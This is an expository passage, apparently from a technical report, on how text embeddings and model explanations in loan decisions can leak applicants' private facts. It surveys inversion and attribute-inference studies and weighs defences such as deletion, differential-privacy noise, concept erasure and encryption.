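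*Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compares what several methods require. Other inversion methods include TEIA (2024), ALGEN (2025) and Zero2Text (2026).

| Method | Use of the encoder | Other data needed |
|---|---|---|
| vec2text | Yes | Many texts with their embeddings |
| TEIA | No | A small leaked set of texts with their embeddings |
| ALGEN | Yes | A few leaked embeddings, without the texts |
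| ZSinvert | Yes | Only the target embedding |
| Zero2Text | Yes | No leaked data beyond the target |

Every method needs either the encoder or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. An attacker can get the encoder if the lender uses one that anyone can download or rent. A private encoder makes the attack harder. TEIA, which works without access to the encoder, reached a word-overlap score of only 0.22 out of 1 on one set of texts embedded with an OpenAI encoder.

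Keeping the encoder's name secret offers less protection. Raelijohn and colleagues showed that an outsider can sometimes identify the encoder from search results alone, because different encoders retrieve different documents for the same odd query. In their main test, queries made of random characters were enough to identify the right encoder among 13 candidates. The outsider must know the document collection and include the right encoder among the candidates, so this threatens a public search service more than a lender's private loan archive.

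### Facts that survive when the wording is lost

Someone who wants to know which applicants have been ill doesn't need their sentences. Attribute inference means predicting a particular fact about a person, such as sex or illness, directly from the embedding. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, treat it as separate from inversion because the fact may not appear in the text at all. They trained classifiers to recognise which of hundreds of authors had written a text, using 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author. With one type of encoder, these classifiers were 1.5 to 3 times as accurate as earlier methods of recognising writing style. Removing an applicant's name from a table of embeddings may therefore not be enough if she has also posted elsewhere under her own name. (Song and Raghunathan also tested membership inference, which here means working out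 whether a text was used to train the encoder. It worked less well, and it matters to a lender mainly if the lender trains an encoder on its own applications.)

Labelled examples aren't always necessary. Zhu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Privacy Risks of Embeddings Induced by Large Language Models*, embedded each possible answer, such as each occupation in a list, and chose the one closest to the text's embedding. They also tried reconstructing the text first and comparing the possible answers with the reconstruction. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the encoder BGE-large.

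| Fact | Source | From the embedding | From the reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Wikipedia biographies | 95.3 | 94.1 |
| Occupation | Wikipedia biographies | 95.0 | 92.2 |
| Birth date | Wikipedia biographies | 74.2 | 58.1 |
| Criminal charge | US criminal cases | 71.6 | 52.7 |
| Where the patient went next | Emergency department notes | 53.8 | 50.4 |
| Blood pressure | Emergency department notes | 43.1 | 25.4 |

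The criminal cases show most clearly that an embedding can preserve a fact even when the original wording can't be recovered. The cases averaged about 180 words, and their reconstructions had a word-overlap score of only 0.32 out of 1. Even so, the right charge could be identified directly from the embedding in 72% of cases. In every row, information was lost when the text was reconstructed first, so an audit that tests only inversion will underestimate what someone can find out.

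Some of these figures are less alarming than they look. Wikipedia biographies usually state a person's nationality and occupation in the opening sentence. An accuracy of 54% in predicting where a patient went next means little unless it is well above the share of patients who went to the most common destination.

Ji, Sun and colleagues (2026) report contrary evidence in *Can We Generate Portable Representations for Clinical Time Series Data Using LLMs?* They had a language model summarise 48 hours of intensive care measurements, embedded the summaries, and trained models to predict each patient's age and sex. The models for sex gave the same answer for every patient. Age was no easier to predict from the embeddings than from other representations of the same records.

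The summaries rarely mentioned age or sex, which probably explains much of this result. An applicant who writes about her maternity leave gives the encoder far more information about her sex. Predicting sex also failed with every other representation, including tables of the measurements themselves, some of which normally differ between men and women. The test may therefore have been too weak to detect information that was there. Ji and colleagues say their results don't rule out inversion or membership inference.

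### Recoverable facts and facts that affect the decision

An applicant's sex may be predictable from her embedding without having affected the decision, just as an active dictionary feature may add nothing to a score. Suppose that mentioning maternity leave shifts an embedding by (0.1, 0.2). Someone looking for that shift could find it, but with the earlier weights (2, −1), it changes the score by 2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.2 = 0. A shift of (0.2, 0.1) would be equally easy to find and would raise the score by 0.3.

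A decision can also depend on a fact while revealing little about it. Suppose a model approves 51% of men and 49% of otherwise identical women. The model treats some applicants differently because of their sex, but someone who guessed that each approved applicant was a man would be right only 51% of the time.

An auditor can test whether a fact is recoverable by trying to predict it from the embeddings, and can use the rewriting test described earlier to check whether the decision depends on it. If the fact is recoverable, the company has a reason to protect or delete the stored embeddings, whereas dependence is a reason to change the model, even if nobody outside the company ever sees an embedding.

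Hiring provides an example of dependence in a system built on embeddings. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), cited in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025), concerns bias in systems that screen résumés by retrieval. Such a system ranks résumés by how similar their embeddings are to that of the job description. If changing only the name on a résumé lowers its similarity from 0.71 to 0.69 (invented figures), and the last place on the shortlist goes to a résumé with 0.70, the candidate misses the shortlist because of the name. The study is now dated because employers can choose newer encoders that may behave differently.

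More recent studies test language models that take the résumé as input and output an answer directly, so they show how to measure dependence but not how embeddings behave. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compares how often thirteen models accepted male and female candidates. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 percentage points, two models showed no gap, and the rest favoured women, by as much as 5.8 points for Claude 3 Haiku. An auditor therefore can't assume the direction of a bias, or that one model's result applies to another.

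Comparing male with female names can miss an effect that both share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) also scored each résumé without a name. One model rated an underqualified candidate lower with either a male or a female name than with no name, and another model rated a well-qualified candidate higher with either. A lender could add a similar control by testing applications that give no reason for the gap in work alongside versions that mention illness or childcare.

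### Decoding embeddings in order to interpret them

In *ctELM*, Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) set out to reconstruct readable text from embeddings to make the embeddings easier to interpret, whereas the research on inversion treats such a reconstruction as a privacy failure. They added a small network to Llama 3.1, a language model with eight billion parameters. The network converts an embedding into the kind of input the model normally receives for a single token, so a user can put an embedding in the middle of a written instruction, much as users of some chatbots can include a picture.

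Ondov and colleagues trained ctELM on 190,654 summaries of clinical trials, with five tasks: reconstruct the summary, write one section of it, explain it in plain language, list five similarities between two trials, and list five differences. The summaries averaged 304 tokens, far beyond the length at which vec2text works well. When the researchers embedded ctELM's reconstructions, the average similarity to the originals was as high as 0.87. Vec2text reached 0.77 after further training on the same summaries, but it uses a much smaller language model.

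They also looked for directions in the embeddings that represent the sex and age of a trial's participants. For sex, they trained a linear classifier to separate trials on men from trials on women, and used the direction at right angles to its boundary. Adding enough of that direction to a trial's embedding made ctELM describe a trial on the other sex, while the rest of the content stayed fairly similar.

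A lender could use such a system to investigate its decision model. The lender could ask how an approved applicant's embedding differs from a refused applicant's, or shift an embedding along an "illness" direction and see whether the score changes. Someone who had stolen the embeddings could use the same software, with the same training, to get a plain-language summary of each applicant's circumstances.

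A decoder is also most useful for explanation when the lender has deleted the original text, since otherwise the lender could just read it. But if the lender can recover the content, so can anyone else with the embedding and a similar decoder, so deleting the text protects much less than it seems to.

Decoded text should not be taken at face value in either use. Ondov and colleagues averaged the embeddings of pairs of trials and had ctELM describe the resulting trials, which had never taken place. Two medically trained members of the team then tried to tell these descriptions from real ones. They chose wrongly in 22 of 50 cases, compared with the 25 errors expected from guessing. The system can therefore produce a convincing account from an embedding that matches no real text. A similar system used on loan applications might invent an illness. Ondov and colleagues also doubt that ctELM would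 work on other kinds of medical text without new training, and they did not test it on clinical notes.

### A leakage audit

An audit should begin with the people who might hold the embeddings, because what they can recover depends on what else they have.

| Holder | What they probably also have | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| A thief with a copy of the database | The encoder, if it is public, and any names stored with the embeddings | ZSinvert or a similar method, and vec2text trained on public text |
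| A vendor that stores the embeddings | The encoder, and perhaps texts from other customers | The same, plus attribute inference |
| An employee | Past applications with their embeddings | Vec2text and attribute classifiers trained on the lender's own texts |

For each holder, the auditor can then follow these steps:

1. **Choose realistic texts.** Use the kinds and lengths of text that the lender actually stores, including the shortest, which tend to be the easiest to recover. Zhu and colleagues found that one word-overlap score fell by more than 43% when texts grew from 20 words to 80. To avoid exposing real applicants, write test applications with fake names and diagnoses.
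2. **Make a serious attempt.** Match the inverter's training to the length of the texts, and allow many corrections and several candidates. A half-hearted attack can make any encoder look safe.
3. **Count recovered facts.** Record how often the names, diagnoses, dates and amounts come back, as well as the overlap with the original wording.
4. **Test attribute inference separately.** Try to predict illness, sex and other sensitive facts straight from the embeddings, with few labelled examples and with none.
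5. **Compare with a baseline guess.** Run the same attack on embeddings that belong to other people, and see how often it gets the facts right by luck.
6. **Test dependence.** Change each sensitive fact in the text and check whether the decision changes.

The third step matters because overlap scores can be badly misleading. Suppose an attack on the invented application returns "Consolidating card debt after six months off work for dental treatment; back full time since March". Fifteen of the sixteen words are right, so the overlap score is 0.94, but the text doesn't reveal the diagnosis. Another attack returns "Borrower had a tumour and wants to clear credit cards". This reveals the illness but scores 0 because it shares no words with the original. In a case study on hospital notes, *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) checks whether ages and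 names of diseases can be recovered, and measures overall similarity separately. In one of its examples, noise damaged the meaning of a reconstructed sentence but failed to hide the sensitive word.

A baseline is essential when testing for common facts, because an attack can sometimes guess them correctly without the embedding. It is less important for exact recovery, because such a guess would hardly ever match a whole sentence. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 test applications mention cancer, and the reconstructions mention it for 80 of those 100 and wrongly for 45 of the other 900. When the auditor shuffles the embeddings among the applicants, 125 reconstructions still mention cancer, but only about 12 or 13 of them belong to people who wrote about it. The embeddings account for the increase from 12 or 13 to 80. An applicant whose reconstruction mentions cancer has a 64% chance of having written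 about it, compared with 10% for an applicant chosen at random.

The auditor should report numbers of people as well as percentages, since even a 5% recovery rate would expose 5,000 applicants in a database of 100,000 applications. Averages can also hide the people at greatest risk, such as those with an unusual name or a very short text.

If the attacks fail, the audit has shown only that these methods failed on these texts. The lender should record the date, the encoder version and the methods used. It should repeat the audit when it changes its encoder, when it starts collecting a new kind of text, and whenever a better attack appears. A better attack is also a reason to retest embeddings the lender no longer uses, because a thief who copied them years ago can try the new method on the old copy. Switching to a safer encoder doesn't protect the people whose data is in that copy.

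## Protecting embeddings and what protection does to explanations

To limit what a thief could copy, a lender might delete an applicant's text, which anyone can read, and keep only the embedding. But the lender can then no longer test which words affected the score, and software may still be able to turn the embedding back into the text.

### What to delete and when

| What the lender keeps | What it can explain later | What a thief could get |
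|---|---|---|
| Text and embedding | Anything the methods described earlier allow | Both |
| Embedding only | Contributions of named features, but not the effect of any words | Whatever inversion or attribute inference recovers |
| Text only | The same as with both, if the old encoder still runs | The text |
| An explanation made at the time of the decision | Only that explanation | The facts it names |
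| None of these | Nothing | Nothing |

A lender that keeps the text can recompute the embedding whenever it needs to, so deleting the embedding costs very little as long as the exact encoder stays available. The lender then has one sensitive record to guard instead of two. (A search system is an exception, because it needs the embeddings of past cases to compare them with new ones.)

An explanation produced at the time of the decision is safer to store than the text if it names only the facts that affected the decision. As evidence, the lender can store a short description of each rewrite with its score, such as "gap in work removed: 0.48". Storing the full rewrites would remove this advantage because they repeat most of the text.

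The drawback is that the lender can't answer questions nobody asked at the time. If the applicant objects that the model misread "back full time", the lender needs her text to test this. She may have a copy, and a lender that stored a keyed fingerprint of the original could confirm that her copy matches. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the text and a secret key. A thief without the key can't use the code to check guesses at the text.

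Deleting all of an applicant's data keeps it from being stolen later, but it leaves her without an explanation and may be illegal. Regulation B requires American lenders to keep a consumer's application, and other written or recorded information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying her of the decision. That information might include the embedding. EU law requires a lender to delete personal data it no longer needs, but it still needs the text while it may have to explain or defend a refusal. Where the law allows, a lender can reasonably write the explanation on the day of the decision, delete the embedding, and keep the text encrypted until the time for complaints has passed. It should then delete the text too, including from its backups.

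### Adding noise

A lender that has to keep or share embeddings can add random noise to them. It replaces each embedding e with e + z, where each coordinate of z is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

Small amounts of noise add up over many coordinates. In an embedding of length 1 with 1,536 coordinates, a typical coordinate has a magnitude of about 0.026. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate, the noise vector has a length of about σ√1536, or 39σ, and is nearly at right angles to the embedding. The cosine similarity between the noisy embedding and the original is therefore about 1/√(1 + 1536σ²).

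| Noise per coordinate (σ) | Length of the noise vector | Cosine similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| 0.05 | 1.96 | 0.45 |
| 9.7 | 380 | 0.003 |

The last row shows the amount of noise that a strong differential privacy guarantee calls for. A randomised procedure M gives this guarantee for individual texts if, for any two texts a and b and any set of outputs O,

Pr[M(a) in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(b) in O] + δ

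Here ε is the privacy budget and δ is a small allowance for failure. If ε is 1, then apart from this allowance, no noisy embedding can be more than about 2.7 times as likely to come from one text as from another. Suppose a thief thinks there is a 10% chance that an applicant mentioned cancer. Seeing the noisy embedding could raise that to at most 23% at ε = 1, but to as much as 99.96% at ε = 10.

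The classical formula for the noise, which Du, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *DP-Forward*, set out before improving on it, is

σ = S × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

The sensitivity, S, is the greatest possible distance between the embeddings of two texts. For embeddings of length 1, S is 2, because two embeddings can point in opposite directions. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 9.7 and the noise vector is about 380 times as long as the embedding, so no decision model could learn anything useful from the noisy embeddings.

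An exact calculation adds less noise than the classical formula, but it still gives about 7.5 per coordinate, so it doesn't solve the problem. So much noise is needed because the guarantee covers any two texts. The noise has to hide whether the applicant wrote about card debt or van repairs, which is the kind of information the decision model needs.

The exact calculation can also find the ε for a given amount of noise. Noise of 0.05 per coordinate, which already reduces the cosine similarity to 0.45, corresponds to an ε of about 970, far too large to be a useful formal guarantee. The same noise may still defeat vec2text, and a lender can test whether it does. But such a test covers only the attacks the lender tried, while a guarantee with a small ε limits every attack, including those not yet invented.

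A lender should add the noise once and store the result. If it adds fresh noise each time a vendor requests the same embedding, the vendor can average the copies. Averaging 100 copies reduces noise of 0.05 to 0.005 and brings the cosine similarity with the original embedding back to 0.98. Differential privacy accounts for this by adding up the privacy budgets of repeated releases.

Training the decision model privately is a separate protection. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits how much each training record can change the model's weights and adds noise to those changes. Du and colleagues note that this protects past borrowers' records but adds no noise to the embedding of a new applicant's text. In their tests, DP-SGD gave no protection against two inversion attacks. Their method adds noise to the encoder's internal numbers during both training and use. It cut inversion success by up to 88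 percentage points and reduced attribute inference to roughly the level of always guessing the most common answer. Accuracy on three language tasks was close to that of unprotected models, probably in part because the protected models had learned from noisy inputs.

### When the noise decides

If the lender scores the clean embedding and adds noise only to the copies it sends elsewhere, its explanations don't change. If the decision model receives the noisy embedding, for example because a vendor runs it, the noise becomes part of the decision. For a linear model,

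w·(e + z) = w·e + w·z

In the rotation example, w·e is 0.4. Suppose the noise is (0.1, −0.1), which adds 0.3 and brings the score to 0.7. If the lender refuses anyone above 0.5, it refuses this applicant because of the noise. Nothing she wrote accounts for the 0.3, so an honest lender would have to tell her in the notice that random noise caused the refusal.

The lender can still test the effect of her words if it adds the same noise to every version of her text, because w·z then cancels out of the comparison. But the lender then has to store the noise, and anyone who has both the noise and the noisy embedding can recover the clean embedding by subtraction.

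The lender could instead rerun each version with many random draws. It might find that it would refuse the full text 70% of the time and the text without the work gap 20% of the time (invented figures). That describes the system accurately, but the applicant would also learn that someone with an identical application might have been approved. The lender can avoid this problem by scoring the clean embedding inside its own systems.

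### Noise aimed at chosen facts

A lender that mainly wants to hide illness can add the most noise where the embedding encodes illness. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* presents a method for this called SPARSE. The user lists the words to protect, and software collects sentences containing them and makes copies without those words. It then trains a classifier to tell the originals' embeddings from the copies', along with a mask that blocks as many coordinates as possible. The coordinates the classifier still needs get the most noise.

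The table compares SPARSE with a method that adds equal noise to all coordinates, both at a privacy budget of 10. The attack is vec2text. All figures are percentages, and the last row shows how well the embeddings still work for comparing sentences.

| | No protection | Equal noise | SPARSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive words recovered, general sentences | 60 | 22 | 19 |
| Diseases recovered, hospital notes | 70 | 23 | 18 |
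| Symptoms recovered, hospital notes | 83 | 38 | 29 |
| Patient's sex recovered, hospital notes | 88 | 43 | 28 |
| Usefulness, general sentences | 74 | 61 | 65 |

Adding noise provides most of the protection, and targeting the noise adds a further, usually modest gain. The results also depend on the attack. Vec2text recovered more sensitive words from the general sentences than a simple classifier did when the embeddings were unprotected (60% against 53%), but fewer when they were protected with SPARSE (19% against 30%). A lender that tested its defence only with vec2text would therefore overestimate the protection.

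SPARSE has a formal guarantee, but a weaker kind in which the limit loosens as two texts become less alike. For equal noise, the factor e^ε becomes e^(ε × distance). The toy embeddings of the cancer patient and the Visa applicant are 0.17 apart, so at ε = 10 a noisy embedding can be at most about six times as likely to come from one as from the other. The cancer patient and the van owner are 1.22 apart, so the factor is about 200,000. The guarantee makes it hard to tell one sick applicant from another, but it barely limits what a thief can learn about whether an applicant was ill.

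Noise aimed at specific words also affects related words. When SPARSE protected the names of weekdays, it reduced recovery of the target words by 76%, of similar words by 46% and of unrelated words by 12%. Protecting "cancer" would probably also partly hide "tumour". It might also obscure "six months off work", which the lender has a legitimate reason to use.

*TextCrafter* (Tang, Jiang and Niu, 2025) trains a network to select the noise. The training rewards noise that keeps the embedding close to the original, leads a classifier to label it free of personal information, and moves it towards the centre of a cluster of other embeddings. On four datasets, vec2text exactly recovered 32% to 84% of the unprotected texts but almost none of those protected with TextCrafter. Classification accuracy fell from 86–98.5% to 74.5–79%. Plain Gaussian noise gave similar privacy, but accuracy was 6 to 12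 points lower than with TextCrafter.

A drop of 11.5 to 23 points in accuracy is a large loss for a lender, considering how little text improved predictions in the Lending Club study. In Tang and colleagues' method, ε is the length of the noise vector, so a larger value means stronger protection, although they call it a privacy budget. They prove that the noise always has this length, but this doesn't limit what an attacker can learn. Their privacy measures all compare reconstructed text with the original, so they don't show whether someone could still infer an illness directly from the embedding.

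### Concept erasure

Noise makes a fact harder to detect, whereas concept erasure alters the embeddings so that a given class of models can no longer predict a chosen attribute from them. The simplest version deals with linear models. Suppose the embeddings of applications that mention illness average (0.8, 0.3) and the others average (0.2, 0.3). The averages differ only in coordinate 1, so the lender sets it to the same value for every application. The two groups then have the same average, and a linear model trained in the usual way can predict illness no better than it could without the embedding. In real embeddings, the averages usually differ in many coordinates, so the lender removes the direction that runs from one average to the other.

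Nonlinear models may still detect which applicants mention illness. Suppose two further coordinates are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for applicants who mention illness, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for everyone else. Both groups average (0, 0), so linear erasure doesn't change these coordinates. But their product is 1 for every applicant who mentions illness and −1 for everyone else. A decision tree can capture this pattern with two levels of splits, and some banks use models built from decision trees for credit scoring. The guarantee also doesn't cover inverters such as vec2text, which aren't linear.

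Anyone at the lender who has the text and both models can still explain decisions after erasure, because the erasure is one more step between the encoder and the decision model. The word tests also help check the erasure, because deleting "for cancer treatment" should now hardly change the score. The lender should run this test for individual applicants, because the guarantee concerns how well a model predicts illness across the whole group, so one person's score may still change.

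Erasure can also change the other reasons. People who mention illness are more likely to mention time off work, so the difference between the two averages partly reflects the work gap, and removing that direction removes some information about the gap. To reduce this side effect, the lender could write pairs of example texts that differ only in the mention of illness and calculate the direction from those. This would also avoid the need to sort real customers by diagnosis.

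### Encryption and access control

Ordinary encryption scrambles stored data so that only someone with the key can read it. Decryption restores the embedding exactly, so accuracy is unchanged and every explanation remains available to people who hold the key. Encryption doesn't protect the data from those people, or from an intruder who takes over the software that decrypts it.

Access control can narrow that gap. For example, a complaints handler could enter a case number, and software would log the request, fetch the text, run the tests and return only the reasons. The handler would never see the embedding. A developer might get the embeddings without the applicants' names, though as noted earlier, removing names doesn't always hide who wrote a text.

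Homomorphic encryption goes further by letting a vendor calculate a score from encrypted data without decrypting it. Only the lender, which holds the key, can read the result. The vendor can't explain the score, but the lender can still run the usual tests, though slowly. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (Samuelson, 2026) reports that in CryptoNets, an image classification system, a 784-byte picture grew to about 367.5 megabytes when encrypted on its own. It puts the time for one prediction at tens to hundreds of seconds.

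Exact Shapley values for the applicant's sixteen words require scoring 65,536 versions of the text, which would take more than a week at ten seconds per prediction. But CryptoNets could process 4,096 pictures together, and a lender that did the same with versions of a text would need only 16 runs. Samuelson proposes a competing method, so his choice of examples may make encryption look worse than it has to be.

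### VEIL and the claim of impossible inversion

Samuelson is an executive at the technology company Integrated Quantum Technologies. His alternative, called VEIL, keeps the original data and the encoder inside the organisation. The encoder compresses each record into a few numbers, and only those go to the outside computers that train and run the decision model. The organisation gets the predictions back and explains them internally, using the original features. For a loan refusal, the lender could change the applicant's income or a phrase in her text, encode the new version and see whether the outcome changes. The outside vendor doesn't have the information to explain the decision.

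This division of labour is sensible and would be useful even with an ordinary encoder. Samuelson makes much stronger claims about the compressed numbers, writing that it is "logically impossible for an inverse to exist".

The proof rests on a theorem about continuous functions. If an encoder turns D numbers into fewer than D, and the possible inputs fill some region of the D-dimensional space, then some different inputs must produce the same output. Samuelson states the condition on the inputs, which is that they must not lie on a low-dimensional surface that the attacker knows about. But plausible loan applications are separate points rather than a filled region, and an encoder can keep separate points distinct while using far fewer numbers. For example, keeping only the first coordinate of (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) gives 0.6, 0.8 and 0. An attacker with the encoder and a list of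 likely texts could match each stolen output to its text. Even when several texts share an output, all of them might mention cancer, and the attacker would still learn that detail.

If long inputs are exponentially unlikely, a thief who has only the compressed numbers faces finite uncertainty about the input. With 32 bits per number, uncertainty can grow only in proportion to the input's length, and weighting each length by its probability gives a finite sum, just as 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + … equals 2. Samuelson argues that the uncertainty is infinite even in this case, because the thief has to consider inputs of every possible length.

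His experiments are more informative than the proof, although none used dense text embeddings. The closest used weighted word counts from company reports. On a public dataset of loan applications, VEIL compressed 737 features to two numbers and reached an AUC of 0.773, against 0.758 for the original features. This result is less surprising given that the encoder had itself learned to predict default, so most of the prediction in effect happened inside the lender rather than in the decision model.

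Samuelson also trained a decoder to reconstruct the inputs, and on eight datasets it never did significantly better than guessing the average record. The decoder seems to have been weak, though. One dataset consisted of handwritten digits, and the digit could be predicted from the compressed numbers 98.6% of the time. A decoder that drew the average image of the predicted digit should have done better than guessing the average of all the images.

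Attribute inference succeeded on two of the eight datasets, both image datasets. In each case the attribute was closely tied to what the model predicted, such as whether a digit was odd. Compression that keeps what predicts the outcome will tend to keep private facts that also predict it. If illness predicts default among a lender's past borrowers, two compressed numbers may be enough to reveal a borrower's illness. Samuelson accepts that such attributes need their own leakage tests, and recommends against storing anything that would let someone link the compressed numbers to other data about the same person.

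### Explaining models trained on privately rewritten text

Dhaini and colleagues tested how differential privacy affects explanations of text models. They protected the texts themselves, not the embeddings, so the results apply only indirectly to a lender that adds noise to embeddings. They used short film-review sentences (SST-2), news articles (AG News) and customer reviews (Trustpilot), and rewrote each dataset in three ways:

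- A word-level method replaces each word with a random one, favouring words of similar meaning, with an ε of 1, 2 or 3 per word.
- A language model paraphrases the text with extra randomness, with an ε of 118 to 165 per token.
- A third method encodes the whole text, adds noise and turns the result back into text, with an ε of 500 to 1,500 per text.

They trained five language models on each version and explained the predictions with four methods: LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and plain gradients.

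The results combine accuracy and faithfulness into one score:

score = α × accuracy + (1 − α) × faithfulness

Accuracy here is the F1 score, a standard measure for classifiers, and faithfulness is the average of versions of the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests. All the measures are rescaled to run from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best. With equal weights, the average score on AG News was 0.771 without protection, 0.349 with the strictest word-level setting and 0.834 with the loosest. The strictest whole-text setting scored 0.307.

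The study reports the score for three values of α, so simple algebra can separate the score's two parts. Without that step, a reader could too quickly conclude that mild protection improves explanations.

| Dataset and protection | Combined score | Accuracy part | Faithfulness part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, none | 0.771 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| AG News, word-level, ε = 1 | 0.349 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| AG News, word-level, ε = 3 | 0.834 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
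| SST-2, none | 0.593 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| SST-2, paraphrase, ε = 165 | 0.579 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| Trustpilot, none | 0.593 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Trustpilot, whole text, ε = 1,500 | 0.679 | 0.95 | 0.41 |

On Trustpilot, the combined score rose even though the explanations became less faithful. Dhaini and colleagues write that the benefit of privacy is clearest where explanation matters most, which they give as α = 0.75, but in their formula that value puts most of the weight on accuracy.

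Faithfulness rose on AG News, but so did accuracy, which is odd after random word swaps. The unprotected scores varied much more between models, with a standard deviation of 0.13 against 0.02 for the loosest word-level setting. One or more of the unprotected models may have trained badly, which would make the protected ones look better by comparison.

The formal protection in the better-scoring settings is also weak. A budget of 3 per word adds up to 48 over the applicant's sixteen words, and a budget of 118 per token adds up to 2,242 over her nineteen tokens. Dhaini and colleagues did not assess the strength of these guarantees and warn against comparing the three methods.

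Rewriting can also lead an explanation to cite words the applicant never wrote, which no faithfulness score can detect. Suppose the word-level method turns "six months off work for cancer treatment" into "five weeks off duty for tumour therapy". An explanation that highlights "five weeks" could be perfectly faithful to the model, but the applicant could rightly object that the lender had judged her on a false statement. Finding the error requires both versions, so a lender that rewrites texts for privacy and then deletes the originals can't give her a reason she can check.

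### Explaining privately trained models

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, studied private training on chest X-rays, not text. They trained three types of image network to recognise tuberculosis, pneumonia and healthy lungs, normally and with DP-SGD at six privacy budgets from 0.4 to 10. They compared the explanations pixel by pixel wherever the private and normal versions gave the same diagnosis.

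Accuracy mostly held up, but the two versions' explanations did not match. With integrated gradients and a form of SHAP, more than 45% of the pixels counted for the diagnosis in one version and against it in the other. For the other three methods, the average rank correlation between the pixels that counted in favour in each version was at most 0.32.

Manna and Sett conclude that standard explanation methods are incompatible with privately trained models. But they also found that the private models responded to changes in their internal features very differently from the normal ones, so the explanations may have differed because the models worked differently. In that case, an explanation of the private model could still be faithful to it. Comparing pairs of normal models trained from different random starts would help show how much of the difference in explanations comes from privacy.

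A lender should explain the model that made the decision. If it trains a private model to make decisions and keeps the normal one for analysis, the two may produce the same refusal for different reasons. A notice based on the normal model would then give the applicant the wrong reasons.

Manna and Sett propose keeping the normal model and adding noise to the explanation. They divide the heatmap of important pixels into blocks, average each block and add noise. A doctor reviews the diagnosis and the noisy heatmap before the patient sees either. The results became useful at ε = 4 and above. The guarantee is narrow because they set the noise to hide differences in at most 16 pixels, and the model has no protection.

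The approach works poorly for word shares. The earlier Shapley values were 0.19 for "six months off work" and 0.12 for "cancer treatment". If the lender added separate random noise to each value from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 0.1, their order would reverse about a third of the time, and the notice would then give the applicant the wrong main reason. By contrast, a doctor can still use a blurred heatmap to find the right part of a lung.

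## What an explanation discloses and to whom

An explanation of a loan refusal can reveal facts about the applicant, about past borrowers and about the lender's model. How much harm this does depends mostly on who reads it. For example, the applicant already knows that she took six months off work, but the lender's software vendor would learn it from the explanation.

### Repeating what the applicant wrote

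If the notice mentions only the six months off work, the only new thing the applicant learns about herself is that the gap counted against her, which is what she needs to know. Explanation and privacy barely conflict here, and adding noise to the reason would mislead her without hiding anything from her.

The remaining risk is that a partner or housemate may open the letter, and even "six months off work" hints at illness. The lender can limit this risk by naming only facts that affected the decision, and by putting the reason in an online account that only the applicant can open. An American lender can also send a notice telling the applicant that she may ask for the reasons. This keeps the reasons out of the letter, but some applicants will never ask for them.

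### Revealing an inference she never stated

In an invented example, another applicant writes "Catching up on bills after a hard winter; seeing someone every week and back at my desk." The lender's sparse autoencoder has a feature named "recovering from depression", and that feature contributes most to her refusal. She never mentioned depression, and the person she sees every week may be a debt adviser.

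Telling her about the inference may upset her, but she is the person best placed to correct it, and she can't dispute it unless she knows about it. The privacy risk comes from other people reading it. Once the lender writes the inference into her file, staff can read a new statement about her health, true or not, and a thief can copy it.

So the lender should check whether the feature's name is right before recording it as a fact about her. It can change "seeing someone" to "seeing a debt adviser" and rerun the system. If her estimated risk doesn't change, the name may be wrong. If the risk falls, the model may well have been treating the phrase as a sign of illness. The lender then has to remove that from future decisions, for the legal reasons given earlier, and still owes her the true reason for the refusal she has already received.

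### Staff, vendors and auditors

A list showing how much each word contributed to a decision can reveal a person's diagnosis to everyone who opens it. Removing the words but keeping the numbers protects the person less than it seems to.

In the four-question model described earlier, the illness question has a weight of 0.5. If one applicant in five mentions illness, the SHAP share of that question is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = +0.40 for those who do and 0.5 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.10 for everyone else. A vendor that sees only the shares can therefore tell which applicants mentioned illness.

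The same arithmetic can expose a whole embedding. In the rotation example, the coordinates' shares were 1.2 and −0.8, the weights were 2 and −1, and the averages were zero. Dividing each share by its weight gives (0.6, 0.8), which is the embedding. Anyone with the weights, the averages and a table of coordinate shares can recover every coordinate that has a non-zero weight, and then try to reconstruct the text. A lender should protect such a table as carefully as the embeddings.

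An attacker may be able to infer sensitive attributes even when nobody can reverse the calculation exactly. Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, assumed an attacker who has a separate set of records with known race and sex. The attacker obtains the system's explanations for those records and trains a second model to predict race or sex from the attributions. The table shows the average F1 score, where 1 is perfect, over four tabular datasets and four attribution methods.

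| What the attacker sees | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| All shares, with race and sex among the inputs | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Only the shares of race and sex themselves | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| All shares, with race and sex left out of the inputs | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The last row matters most to a lender that has deleted a sensitive question and believes its explanations are now safe. But an F1 score can be high simply because the group the attacker is trying to detect is large. If 85% of the records belong to that group, naming it every time gives an F1 of 0.92. Duddu and Boutet checked that their attack models beat random guessing on the attacker's own records, so the leak is probably real, but the table doesn't show how much better the attacks do than guessing.

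They also argue that the attack exploits something the model memorised, because race and sex had almost no correlation with the other inputs. I don't find this convincing, because they report correlations with one input at a time, and several inputs can predict sex together even if none does so alone. The two coordinates in the concept erasure example predicted illness in this way. Either way, a vendor that has never seen the inputs could still learn an applicant's sex from the explanation.

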